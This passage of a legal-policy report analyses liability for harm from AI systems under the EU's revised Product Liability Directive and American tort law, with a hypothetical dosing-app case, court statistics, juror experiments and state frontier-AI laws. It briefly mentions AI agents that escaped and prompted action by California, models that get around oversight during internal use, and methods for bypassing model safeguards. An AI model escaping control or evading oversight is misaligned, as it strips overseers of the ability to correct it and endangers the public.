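Developers of general-purpose models can be liable too. If a company builds a tutoring app on another firm's model and a defect in the model makes the app dangerous, an injured pupil can sue both companies for the full amount. The model's developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions. When a developer is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is liable as well. The AI Act requires most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, so a claimant in Lyon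 may not have to pursue a Californian company.

Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of private data. A firm has no claim under the directive if an AI agent wipes its servers, and neither does a job applicant if a hiring system rejects her because of her race. But national law may not cap the damages, so Germany has to give up its old limit of €85 million for injuries from the same defect. The manufacturer also remains fully liable when a third party's misconduct contributes to the damage, for example when a hacker exploits a security flaw that makes a home robot defective.

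Bad advice is a harder case because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her skin. The Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

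A developer whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice will cite this case. The claimant can answer that the chatbot composes the advice itself, whereas a newspaper only prints what its columnist wrote. She can also cite the preamble, which states that software can cause damage "through its execution". Her argument seems strong for an app that calculates medicine doses, but weaker for a general chatbot that repeats an error from a published book.

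### No stricter rules and no weaker ones

Article 3 of the revised directive forbids member states to keep or introduce rules that diverge from it, "including more stringent or less stringent provisions", unless the directive itself allows them. Since 2002, the Court of Justice had read the 1985 directive as imposing much the same maximum harmonisation, so Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's comparison of national drafts, is wrong to describe it as a departure from that directive.

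In *González Sánchez*, a Spanish patient alleged that a blood transfusion had infected her with hepatitis C. An older Spanish consumer law was more favourable to her than the law Spain passed to implement the directive. The Court held that a member state could not keep a more generous general system of liability for defective products, so injured people could lose rights they already had.

On the same day, the Court ruled that France had breached the directive, partly by letting people claim for property damage below the €500 threshold that then applied. France was slow to comply, and in 2006 the Court ordered it to pay €31,650 for each further day of delay. A member state can therefore face financial penalties if it keeps rules that are more generous to injured people than the directive allows.

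The ban covers only liability for defective products, and national law still governs claims for negligence or breach of contract. This could limit Italy's new presumption that a breach of the AI Act caused the claimant's harm. Italian judges can probably apply the presumption in negligence cases, but in a product liability case it would favour the claimant more than the directive does, because the directive presumes causation only under narrower conditions.

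### Getting the manufacturer's documents

Under Article 9, once a claimant in court proceedings has presented facts and evidence that make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. According to the preamble, the manufacturer should also create new documents where necessary by compiling or sorting what it has. The court can require it to present technical material in an understandable form. The manufacturer can also request evidence from the claimant, such as her chat history.

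This is a considerable change for Germany, because German civil procedure has traditionally not required parties to help their opponents build a case. DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement from the German chambers of commerce, objected that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of that procedure and would force companies to produce elaborate documentation. The objection is understandable, but it applies to the directive, which left Germany no choice about the main rule.

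The German government's bill of February 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), put the cost of disclosure to businesses at about €26,000 a year in total. That looks far too low if even a few AI cases reach court, since reviewing one developer's test records could cost more.

Member states must give their courts power to protect trade secrets, but they choose many of the details. Under the German bill, a judge can classify evidence as confidential at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. The judge can then use the measures in Germany's trade secrets law, which include limiting who may read the documents or attend the hearing, and fining people who leak what they learn.

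The preamble lists other matters that the directive does not regulate. National law still decides:

- whether a claimant can get documents before she sues
- how precisely she must describe the documents she wants
- whether people outside the lawsuit must disclose evidence
- what penalties apply to a party that disobeys a disclosure order.

The third of these could matter a great deal for AI. An outside laboratory may have tested a model before release, and a cloud company may store the records of what the model did. One member state could make both hand over their evidence, while another could leave the claimant with only what the manufacturer had kept.

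### When must a court presume a defect?

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 10 relieves the claimant of part of the burden of proof in five situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
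| The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

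The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI, and the preamble names machine learning as a technology that can make proof excessively difficult. The claimant has to argue that she faces such difficulty, but she does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove.

The directive gives no percentage for "likely", and it leaves the ordinary standard of proof to national law. In Ireland a claimant in a civil case wins if her version is more likely than not. A German judge must normally be convinced that it is true, with no reasonable doubt in practical life. Suppose the evidence makes a defect 60% likely. Without a presumption, the Irish claimant can win but the German one would ordinarily lose. If both courts take "likely" to mean more than 50%, the presumption changes little in Ireland but may decide the German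 case. It would therefore bring the two countries' results closer together.

National courts may also differ on how much evidence a rebuttal needs. The directive gives the manufacturer a right to rebut a presumption but sets no standard of proof for doing so. Under German procedure, a party normally defeats a statutory presumption only by proving the opposite. The German bill uses the word "presumed" for the first four situations but a looser phrase, roughly "the court proceeds on the basis", for excessive difficulty. German judges might therefore accept weaker counter-evidence in cases of excessive difficulty.

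### How a breach of the AI Act can establish a defect

The rule on mandatory safety requirements connects product liability with the AI Act. Once the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to meet requirements on accuracy, risk management, human oversight and automatic record-keeping. If a claimant shows that a system failed one of these requirements, the court will presume that it was defective, provided the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.

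The preamble gives the example of a product that cannot record information about its operation, although the law requires it to. Without a presumption of defect, a provider could gain from breaking that rule, because nobody could reconstruct what its system had done.

The condition about the rule's purpose excludes some breaches. A provider that does not test a cancer detection system enough breaks a rule meant to protect patients' health. A provider that fails to register the system in an EU database also breaks the AI Act, but registration does little to stop the system from missing a tumour, so the presumption should not apply.

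It is less certain whether the presumption covers the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers already have to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm to the public. A claimant could argue that this duty is a mandatory safety requirement. The provider would reply that it protects society, not individual users. That reply is fairly convincing if a chatbot has harmed one teenager, but much less so if the claimant was among thousands hurt in an attack that the provider should have guarded against.

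Complying with the AI Act does not protect a manufacturer in the same way. A product can meet every legal requirement and still lack the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. The EU legislature has thus settled whether compliance protects against product liability, but the same question remains open in national fault law.

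### An injured user and an opaque dosing app

Suppose that in 2029 Mrs Keller, a retired teacher in Cologne, uses an app to dose her blood thinner. Each week she enters the result of a home blood test, and the app's machine-learning model recommends a dose. One week it raises the recommended dose by half. She has a brain haemorrhage, and her care costs €70,000.

She sues the manufacturer and files the hospital's report, screenshots of the doses and a letter in which her doctor calls the increase dangerous. This evidence should make her claim plausible. She then asks for the app's records from that week, the results of its tests before release, and other users' complaints about overdoses. The manufacturer objects that the test results are trade secrets and that the complaints are scattered across thousands of emails. The judge can restrict access to the test results and, if the work is proportionate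 to the claim, order the manufacturer to sort the complaints into a list.

If the manufacturer withholds the test results despite the order, the court presumes that the app was defective. If the manufacturer admits that the app was never able to keep records, the court also presumes a defect, because the app breached the AI Act's record-keeping rule.

The case is harder if the manufacturer discloses everything. The records show the higher dose, but even the company's engineers cannot explain why the model set it. Mrs Keller's lawyer can argue that proving the defect is excessively difficult, but still has to show that a defect is likely. The complaints might be enough, for instance if eleven other users reported sudden increases after the same update.

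Bleeding is a typical result of taking too much blood thinner, so once the court has found that the app recommends excessive doses, it will presume that this defect caused the haemorrhage. But if the court presumed a defect only because the manufacturer withheld documents, nobody knows what the defect was, so it is hard to tell which injuries are typical of it. Mrs Keller would then probably also have to argue that causation was excessively difficult to prove.

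The manufacturer now tries to rebut the presumption of defect. Its records show that Mrs Keller typed 1.2 when her testing device had measured 2.1. A reading of 1.2 would have meant that her blood was clotting too easily, and a doctor who saw it would also have raised the dose considerably. The app's response therefore seems reasonable given the number she entered.

She can reply that foreseeable use includes mistakes people make when they are not concentrating, and that a safe app would have asked her to confirm a result so different from the previous week's. The judge must then decide whether the public is entitled to expect such a check. Without the records, though, the manufacturer could not have shown that she had typed the wrong number.

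### Which older judgments still apply?

The Court of Justice developed its limits on national procedure when EU law contained few rules on proof. In *Rewe* (1976), Germany had charged German importers inspection fees on French apples in breach of European law. The importers wanted refunds but had missed the German deadline for challenging the fees. The Court let Germany apply its deadline. It also set the two limits on procedural autonomy, which lawyers now call equivalence (with similar domestic claims) and effectiveness (of rights under EU law).

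*Rewe* is still a good guide wherever the directive leaves a gap. For example, member states decide how precisely a claimant must describe the documents she wants. But a rule that made Mrs Keller identify each test report by its file name would fail the effectiveness test, because only the manufacturer knows the names and she could hardly ever get a report. If the rule applied only to claims under EU law, it would also fail the equivalence test.

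*González Sánchez* also remains good law, and Article 3 now states its main point expressly. *Novo Nordisk* (2014) is a less reliable guide. A German patient believed that an insulin product had destroyed fatty tissue under her skin. German law let patients demand information about side effects from the manufacturer, and the company argued that the 1985 directive did not allow this. The Court upheld the German rule, reasoning that the directive did not regulate access to information and that the rule did not shift the burden of proof.

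The new directive does regulate access to information during a lawsuit, so a member state can no longer rely on the same reasoning to write a broader disclosure rule for that stage. The German right should survive, because it belongs to a special liability system for medicines that existed before 1985, and the new directive preserves such systems. Article 9 also leaves national rules on disclosure before a lawsuit unaffected "where such rules exist". The preamble lists disclosure before trial among the matters that the directive doesn't regulate, which suggests that member states may also introduce new rules, although a company could argue that the words in Article 9 protect only existing ones. If new rules are allowed, a member state could let people injured by AI systems request a developer's test results before they decide whether to sue.

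In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a Frenchman developed symptoms of multiple sclerosis soon after a course of hepatitis B vaccinations and later died. Medical research neither established nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease. French courts could still infer a defect and causation from circumstantial evidence, such as the short interval before the symptoms, the patient's earlier good health and the number of similar cases reported.

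The Court accepted this method, as long as the judge weighed all the evidence and found the vaccine to be the most plausible explanation. But it did not allow a legislature or supreme court to decide in advance that certain facts always establish causation, because that would move the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

Under the judgment, a French judge may still infer that an AI system is defective because several users received the same dangerous instruction within days of an update, but France's highest court may not rule that three such reports always prove a defect. The EU legislature has since written presumptions into Article 10, but that doesn't entitle member states to add more.

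### Risks that nobody could have discovered

The directive gives member states their clearest choice over the development risk defence. Under this defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance. Later knowledge also counts if the developer can still update the product. If researchers publish a new way around a model's safeguards after its release, and the developer could have fixed the model, it cannot defend itself by proving that the method was unknown at release.

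German case law suggests that AI developers will find the development risk defence hard to use. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice refused it to a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded and injured a child. Inspections could not find every tiny crack, but the danger of cracked bottles exploding was well known. Developers likewise know that language models sometimes give false or dangerous answers, even if developers cannot predict which questions will trigger them. The defence would be more plausible for a kind of failure that no researcher had yet seen or seriously predicted.

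Member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products if the exclusions are proportionate and serve a public interest such as public security or health. A member state proposing a new exclusion must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

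The directive therefore expressly permits a national government to make developers of autonomous AI agents liable even for dangers that were undiscoverable. This liability would still apply only to defective products and to the kinds of damage that the directive covers.

### National laws at the deadline

By early December 2026, at least two member states had passed their laws. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a June survey of national progress. Germany's parliament voted on 8 October 2026, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria was late. Its justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

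In June Faegre Drinker listed thirteen states without significant progress, among them France, Spain, Poland and Belgium. Jones Day, however, counted Poland and Lithuania, both on that list, among the states with published drafts. Some of the thirteen may have legislated since June, but probably not all of them have.

| State | Latest reported stage | Development risk defence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
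| Germany | Law published October 2026 | Kept in the bill, except for genetically modified products | Bill follows the directive closely |
| Hungary | Law adopted December 2025 | Kept, with limits for medicines | Broadly follows the directive |
| Finland | Draft, February 2026 | Excluded | Drops "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof |
| Sweden | Draft, with a government proposal expected in autumn 2026 | Kept | Also drops "excessive" |
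| Netherlands | Draft, sent for advisory review | Kept | Doubts about trade secret protection |
| Denmark | Draft, January 2026 | Kept | Distributors must disprove their own fault |

The Finnish and Swedish wording seems hard to reconcile with Article 3. If ordinary difficulties are enough for a claimant to benefit from the presumption, she has an easier case than the directive gives her. National judges may solve the problem by interpreting the law as if it said "excessive". If they don't, a manufacturer could ask the national court to refer the question to the Court of Justice, and after *González Sánchez* the manufacturer would have a good chance of winning.

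Sweden also interprets the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, according to Jones Day. The preamble expressly rejects that reading, stating that claimants should have to show that a defect is likely so that the burden is not reversed.

The drafts also differ on whether a claimant must seek disclosure before relying on excessive difficulty. Sweden's draft expects her to, while Finland's does not require it, although a request may strengthen her case. In the Netherlands, the protections for trade secrets do not apply automatically, and Jones Day doubts that they are strong enough. Dutch judges will have to supply much of the protection that the German bill sets out.

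Businesses mostly want member states to copy the directive and add nothing. GDV, the German insurers' association, welcomed Germany's decision to do so but still expected longer and more complicated lawsuits because the directive leaves many terms undefined. That seems right, because even if all 27 member states copy the word "plausible" into national law, their judges may interpret it differently, at least until the Court of Justice has interpreted it.

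Collective actions will probably differ more between member states than the rules on proof. The directive allows people and organisations to sue on behalf of injured consumers, but it leaves the form of such suits to other EU legislation and to national law. In a German collective action for damages, consumers must register to take part, while a Dutch action can include everyone affected who lives in the Netherlands unless they opt out.

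Suppose an AI photo organiser destroys the family pictures of 40,000 people in Germany and 40,000 in the Netherlands, and recovering them would cost each person €150. If 5% of the Germans register, the German case is worth €300,000, while the Dutch case could be worth nearly €6 million. The same rule on defects would apply to both manufacturers, but the one in the Dutch case would have a much stronger financial reason to test its software.

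### Claims in a member state that is late

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union corrected this date in May 2026 because the original cutoff, after 9 December, left products placed on the market that day outside both directives. A chatbot that went on sale in 2025 remains under the old law until its manufacturer substantially modifies it. Minor updates do not count, but a new model with new abilities and dangers probably would. Since developers often replace their models, many AI products will move to the new rules fairly quickly.

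If a member state has not acted by then, its old product liability law stays in force. As with any directive, an injured person cannot invoke the new one against a company. National judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they do not have to contradict the old law's clear wording.

Austria shows where that limit might lie. Its 1988 law defines a product as a movable physical thing. An Austrian court would struggle to treat a cloud-based chatbot as a product under that definition, even if it wanted to follow the directive. It could follow the directive more easily on disclosure, by making more generous use of its existing powers to order documents, but it could hardly create the full set of presumptions in Article 10.

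The Austrian draft would apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. If parliament passed it in the spring with that date unchanged, it would also cover people injured by those products during the winter. Manufacturers might object that the law is retroactive, although they have known the directive's content since 2024.

If the legislature does not fill the gap, the injured person can still seek compensation from the state. The Court of Justice first recognised such claims in *Francovich* (1991), and in *Dillenkofer* (1996) it held that taking no measures by the deadline is in itself a serious enough breach. The claimant still has to show that the delay caused her loss. In practice she would have to persuade the court that she would have won against the manufacturer under the new rules, without the disclosure those rules would have given her.

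An Austrian user usually cannot avoid Austria's old product liability law by suing in Germany. Under the EU's rules on cross-border claims, a court normally applies the product liability law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there. That law also governs presumptions and the burden of proof. A German judge hearing her claim would therefore normally apply the old Austrian law to decide whether the chatbot was a product.

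## What happens when AI cases reach court?

A state that keeps its tort law gains little safety from it if injured people rarely sue, or if developers change nothing when sued. American federal judges have written hundreds of opinions about AI, but few concern people injured by an AI system.

Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, reviewed 559 federal opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in which AI played a part. In 217, the AI was only a tool in the litigation, typically because someone had filed a document that a chatbot wrote. Of the other 342, 135 concerned intellectual property and 86 concerned consumer protection, which includes claims that companies exaggerated their AI to investors. Only 38 concerned harmful conduct, which covers negligence and other torts.

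Federal courts consider injuries from AI even less often than that number suggests. One of the 38 cases is about a company that allegedly used another firm's AI service without paying. A person affected by an AI system sued the company that owned it in only 15. One example is the litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, in which Uber's model had rated a ride as high-risk but Uber allegedly did not change the driver or warn the passenger.

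The paper concludes that the typical dispute is between corporations. Its counts support this for intellectual property cases but not overall. Corporations were the defendants in 265 of the 342 opinions, but the plaintiffs were individuals in 150 and corporations in 138.

Yu and colleagues also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. About 15% of the incidents (147) involved discrimination or unequal performance, but only 22 opinions dealt with discrimination or bias. Another 261 incidents were failures of safety or reliability, and Yu and colleagues found no clear counterpart to these in the opinions.

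Part of this gap comes from the labels. If someone sued over an injury caused by an unreliable AI system, the study would label the opinion as harmful conduct. The database also counts events while the study counts opinions, and one long lawsuit can produce several opinions. But some of the gap is real, because many incidents never give anyone a claim that a court will hear.

### Cases that end before a court considers the harm

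To sue in federal court, a claimant needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Negligence law separately requires actual harm, and state courts normally apply that requirement even though they need not follow the federal rule on standing. If a model helps an attacker get halfway into a water company's control system before an engineer notices, the residents generally cannot sue the developer for the danger they were in. A regulator or an attorney general can often act earlier, as California did over OpenAI's escaped agents.

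Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, usually because the user accepted a clause in the terms of service. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace entrepreneur, sued Microsoft in 2023 after its Bing chatbot confused him with a man convicted of a terrorism offence. In October 2024 a federal court in Maryland paused the case for arbitration. Arbitrators normally work in private and set no precedent, so other developers learn little from their decisions.

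Many arbitration clauses forbid class actions, and states can do little about it. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act preempts a California rule against class-action waivers. California's chatbot law, SB 243, entitles injured users to at least $1,000 per violation, but a company may be able to make each user bring a claim individually. In the EU, a court can refuse to enforce an unfair arbitration clause in a consumer contract.

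An arbitration clause normally binds only people who agreed to it. The neighbour in the exploding block of flats never accepted the developer's terms, so she could still go to court. Arbitration therefore weakens liability mainly for harm to users. Strangers instead have the problem of persuading a judge that the developer owed them a duty of care.

Yu and colleagues conclude that standing and arbitration often ended claims before a court considered the harm, but they don't count how often. In their clearest example, *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of terrorist attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to the attackers. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims, and it never decided whether the algorithm had contributed to the attacks.

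### What federal opinions leave out

The study searched for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", so it could miss a case in which the judge wrote only "algorithm". A much larger gap is that it left out state courts, which hear most American tort cases. The Raine family's suit and the coordinated ChatGPT suits in San Francisco are in state court.

Disputes over evidence are especially hard to find. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) explains that judges often settle them in interim orders, which are buried in court files and poorly indexed. Published opinions therefore don't reliably show how often claimants obtain a developer's test results, although much of the argument for relying on lawsuits depends on how often they do.

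Settlements also obscure outcomes. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed mass lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. Courts had found for the manufacturer in about 21% of them and for the patients in 8%, but almost all involved some kind of general settlement. If AI cases follow the same pattern, court victories will be a poor measure of how much developers pay. Megan Garcia's case already has, with the parties agreeing to settle after one important ruling.

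### How jurors divide the blame

If a case does reach trial, jurors may have to divide fault among several parties. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how 199 Americans recruited online do this. Each participant read two of four short cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

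Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI system. Just over a third blamed the AI system in at least one case. Participants then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

Three participants first gave the same answer about the manuscript, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways.

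| What the participant did | Victim | Company | User | Victim's compensation for a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Increased every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Moved blame from the company to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The last column assumes that the victim loses compensation in proportion to her own fault and that both defendants can pay.

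In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the victim or the user. That count is based on the assumption that all of the AI's blame should go to the company, so it includes people who simply increased every share in proportion. After an adjustment for this, blame had moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%), and to the victim in only 13. No comparison group divided the fault twice without hearing the legal rule, so some of the changes may reflect participants changing their minds.

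California's AB 316 limits what developers may argue, but jurors might still blame the AI on their own and assign part of its share of the blame to the person it hurt.

The percentages of fault can matter a great deal because some states have thresholds. In Virginia and a few other states, a victim who is even slightly at fault for an accident usually recovers nothing. In most states, she recovers nothing only if her share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. About a dozen states, including California and New York, have no such bar and just reduce her award in proportion to her fault. Thresholds can also affect how much a defendant owes. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect her whole award from any one defendant who is at fault, but some states allow this only if that defendant bears most of the fault.

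In the third round of the experiment, most participants learned one of these rules, and a calculator showed them what their percentages would mean in dollars. Only 10 of 258 answers changed enough to cross the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only proportional rules. One person reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% while giving essentially the same reasons as before. For a $100,000 loss, that change would give the victim $51,000 instead of nothing.

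Together, the threshold rules made answers favouring the victim 3.9 percentage points more common (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a clear effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. For the rule that bars any victim who is at fault, only 14 of 58 answers had put the victim's share of the fault between 1% and 20%, where a sympathetic juror might be tempted to reduce it to zero.

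Participants also chose percentages, not sums of money, and they worked alone from short descriptions, while real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue of actual verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where she would then lose the whole award. That study compared states, so other differences between them may explain the result.

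One recommendation is to hold companies and users jointly and severally liable when they carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would help a victim when jurors blame a user who can't pay, but not when they blame the victim.

### What companies and insurers did

Some chatbot companies became more cautious soon after families sued them. Character Technologies announced new safety measures in October 2024, around the time of Garcia's suit, and a year later it decided to bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 and introduced them the next month.

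The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but in the autumn of 2025 the Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, bereaved parents testified in the Senate, and California enacted SB 243. The deaths would have brought bad publicity even if no court could award damages. To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would need to compare similar companies that did and did not face lawsuits, and nobody seems to have done this for chatbots.

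Insurance could turn the threat of damages into regular supervision, because an insurer can charge careless companies more or demand tests before it covers them. But some insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a commercial insurer, had already drafted a much broader exclusion for some other types of policy.

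Insurers added these exclusions while the main chatbot cases were still pending, so they were probably acting more on fear of future claims than on experience of past ones. A large developer without insurance still has a strong reason to be careful, but a start-up with little to lose has much less reason.

### What happened when other products gained or lost protection

Stronger evidence comes from products whose makers became easier or harder to sue at a known date. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studies medical devices that the FDA moved into less strictly regulated classes. When lower-risk devices such as ventilator tubing moved to the lowest class, their makers no longer needed FDA clearance before selling them. But they also lost the defence that they had complied with federal requirements, which had often protected them in court. Hospitalisations linked to these devices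 were 61–71% lower than Rogers would otherwise have expected.

Liability seems to explain much of the improvement in safety. The improvement was greatest among large firms, which had the most to lose in court. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices, whose makers had been open to lawsuits all along, and safety did not improve.

This is the most encouraging result for a state that can no longer regulate developers but keeps its courts. But the devices were mature and fairly harmless, with an average of 0.2 reported deaths a year before the change. Rogers estimates that this kind of deregulation makes devices more dangerous until they have been on the market for about 63 years, by which time manufacturers know how they fail. A frontier model may have a successor within a year, and its developer is still discovering how it fails. For riskier devices, where the FDA relaxed its review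 but the makers kept their legal protection, Rogers found no clear change in safety and a possible rise in hospitalisations.

The 2008 *Riegel* decision changed the law in the other direction by protecting the makers of fully reviewed devices from many lawsuits. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over those devices fell relative to other high-risk devices. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones, so manufacturers had apparently been holding back some products for fear of lawsuits. Neither study measured whether more patients were injured as a result. The additional devices may have been dangerous, valuable to very ill people, or both.

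Galasso and Luo found signs that lawsuits lead to safer products. Among 45 medical device firms between 1995 and 2020, products introduced during or after litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and firms filed more safety-related patents while a case was running. They did not know how many patients used each device, so falling use may explain some of the drop. But deaths and injuries also became a smaller share of all reported problems, which falling use alone would not explain.

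However, the litigation delayed new products. While it was under way, which was about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely in any given year to seek approval for a new product of the same type. The decline ended soon after the litigation did, and it did not spread to the firm's other products. People in the industry said firms worry that a redesign will look like an admission that the old product was defective. An AI developer could hardly wait seven years to release its next model. Its lawyers might still advise against adding a safeguard during a lawsuit, even though Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits the use of later improvements as proof of negligence.

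Another of their findings bears directly on the FRONTIER Act. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let the makers of about 100 types of device report many problems to an unpublished database. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but hidden reports had no such effect, presumably because lawyers cannot sue over a pattern of injuries they don't know about. If Congress took incident reporting away from the states and the federal government kept the reports confidential, lawsuits against AI developers could become rarer even if the statute did not change tort law.

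Reducing damages can also affect safety. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped malpractice damages for losses such as pain and suffering. For road accidents, the legal review site Jotwell describes the evidence from nearly a dozen studies as mixed, possibly because careless drivers already risk their own lives and the threat of a lawsuit adds little reason to be careful. A developer that releases a dangerous model is more like a hospital, because it mostly puts other people at risk.

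Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied a 1994 federal law that protected the makers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

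This result transfers poorly to AI. The manufacturers had built the planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the law could not make them less careful with those planes. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still fix it after release, and without liability it would have less reason to do so. More careful users might prevent some accidents with chatbots, but the victims of a cyberattack have no control over how the attacker uses a model.

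Medical implants provide the best evidence that liability can hold back useful products. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. DuPont and other large suppliers became reluctant to sell to any implant maker. Galasso and Luo (2019) found in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that patents for implants other than jaw and breast implants, where the original problems had arisen, fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually after four or five years.

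Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI and robotics, where start-ups may go bankrupt and leave large suppliers to face the claims. The risk depends on how much the supplier would lose by withdrawing. Implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business. A company that gives away an open-weight model earns nothing directly from a hospital that builds on it, so it might forbid medical uses to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so refusing such customers would lose them much more revenue. An exemption like the one from 1998 would also suit them poorly, because a developer that trains a model to answer medical questions has helped design the product that gives the advice.

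## Which safety functions can courts perform, and which can they not?

Lawsuits have made some manufacturers more careful. State laws on frontier AI encourage care too, but they also give officials and the public information about dangerous models before those models hurt anyone. Courts are good at finding out what a company did and making it pay damages, but much worse at producing information on a schedule or stopping a company that has not yet harmed anyone.

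California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act share most of their definitions, and all three put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. The RAISE Act and the first Illinois duties start on January 1, 2027. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

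| Function | California | New York | Illinois | Can courts replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow a detailed one | Publish and follow one, from 2028 | Partly |
| Testing | As the framework promises | As the framework promises | As the framework promises | Partly |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Partly, and only after harm |
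| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Hardly at all |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Almost fully |
| Power to stop a release | No | No | No | Rarely |

The three legislatures did not intend to replace lawsuits, and each law preserves people's existing remedies. But New York and Illinois give an injured person no right to sue over a violation, and in all three states only the attorney general can seek the main penalties. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue even for the smallest company that counts as large. The information these laws produce is therefore more useful than their fines.

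### Frameworks and tests

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted law, lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. They include how the developer decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, and how it handles a model that gets around oversight during internal use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe the same topics "in detail".

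None of the three laws prescribes a particular test or level of safety. A developer has to do what its own framework promises, so if it promises a single weak test, it may run only that. Negligence law can require more, because a jury decides what reasonable care was and doesn't have to accept the developer's framework as sufficient.

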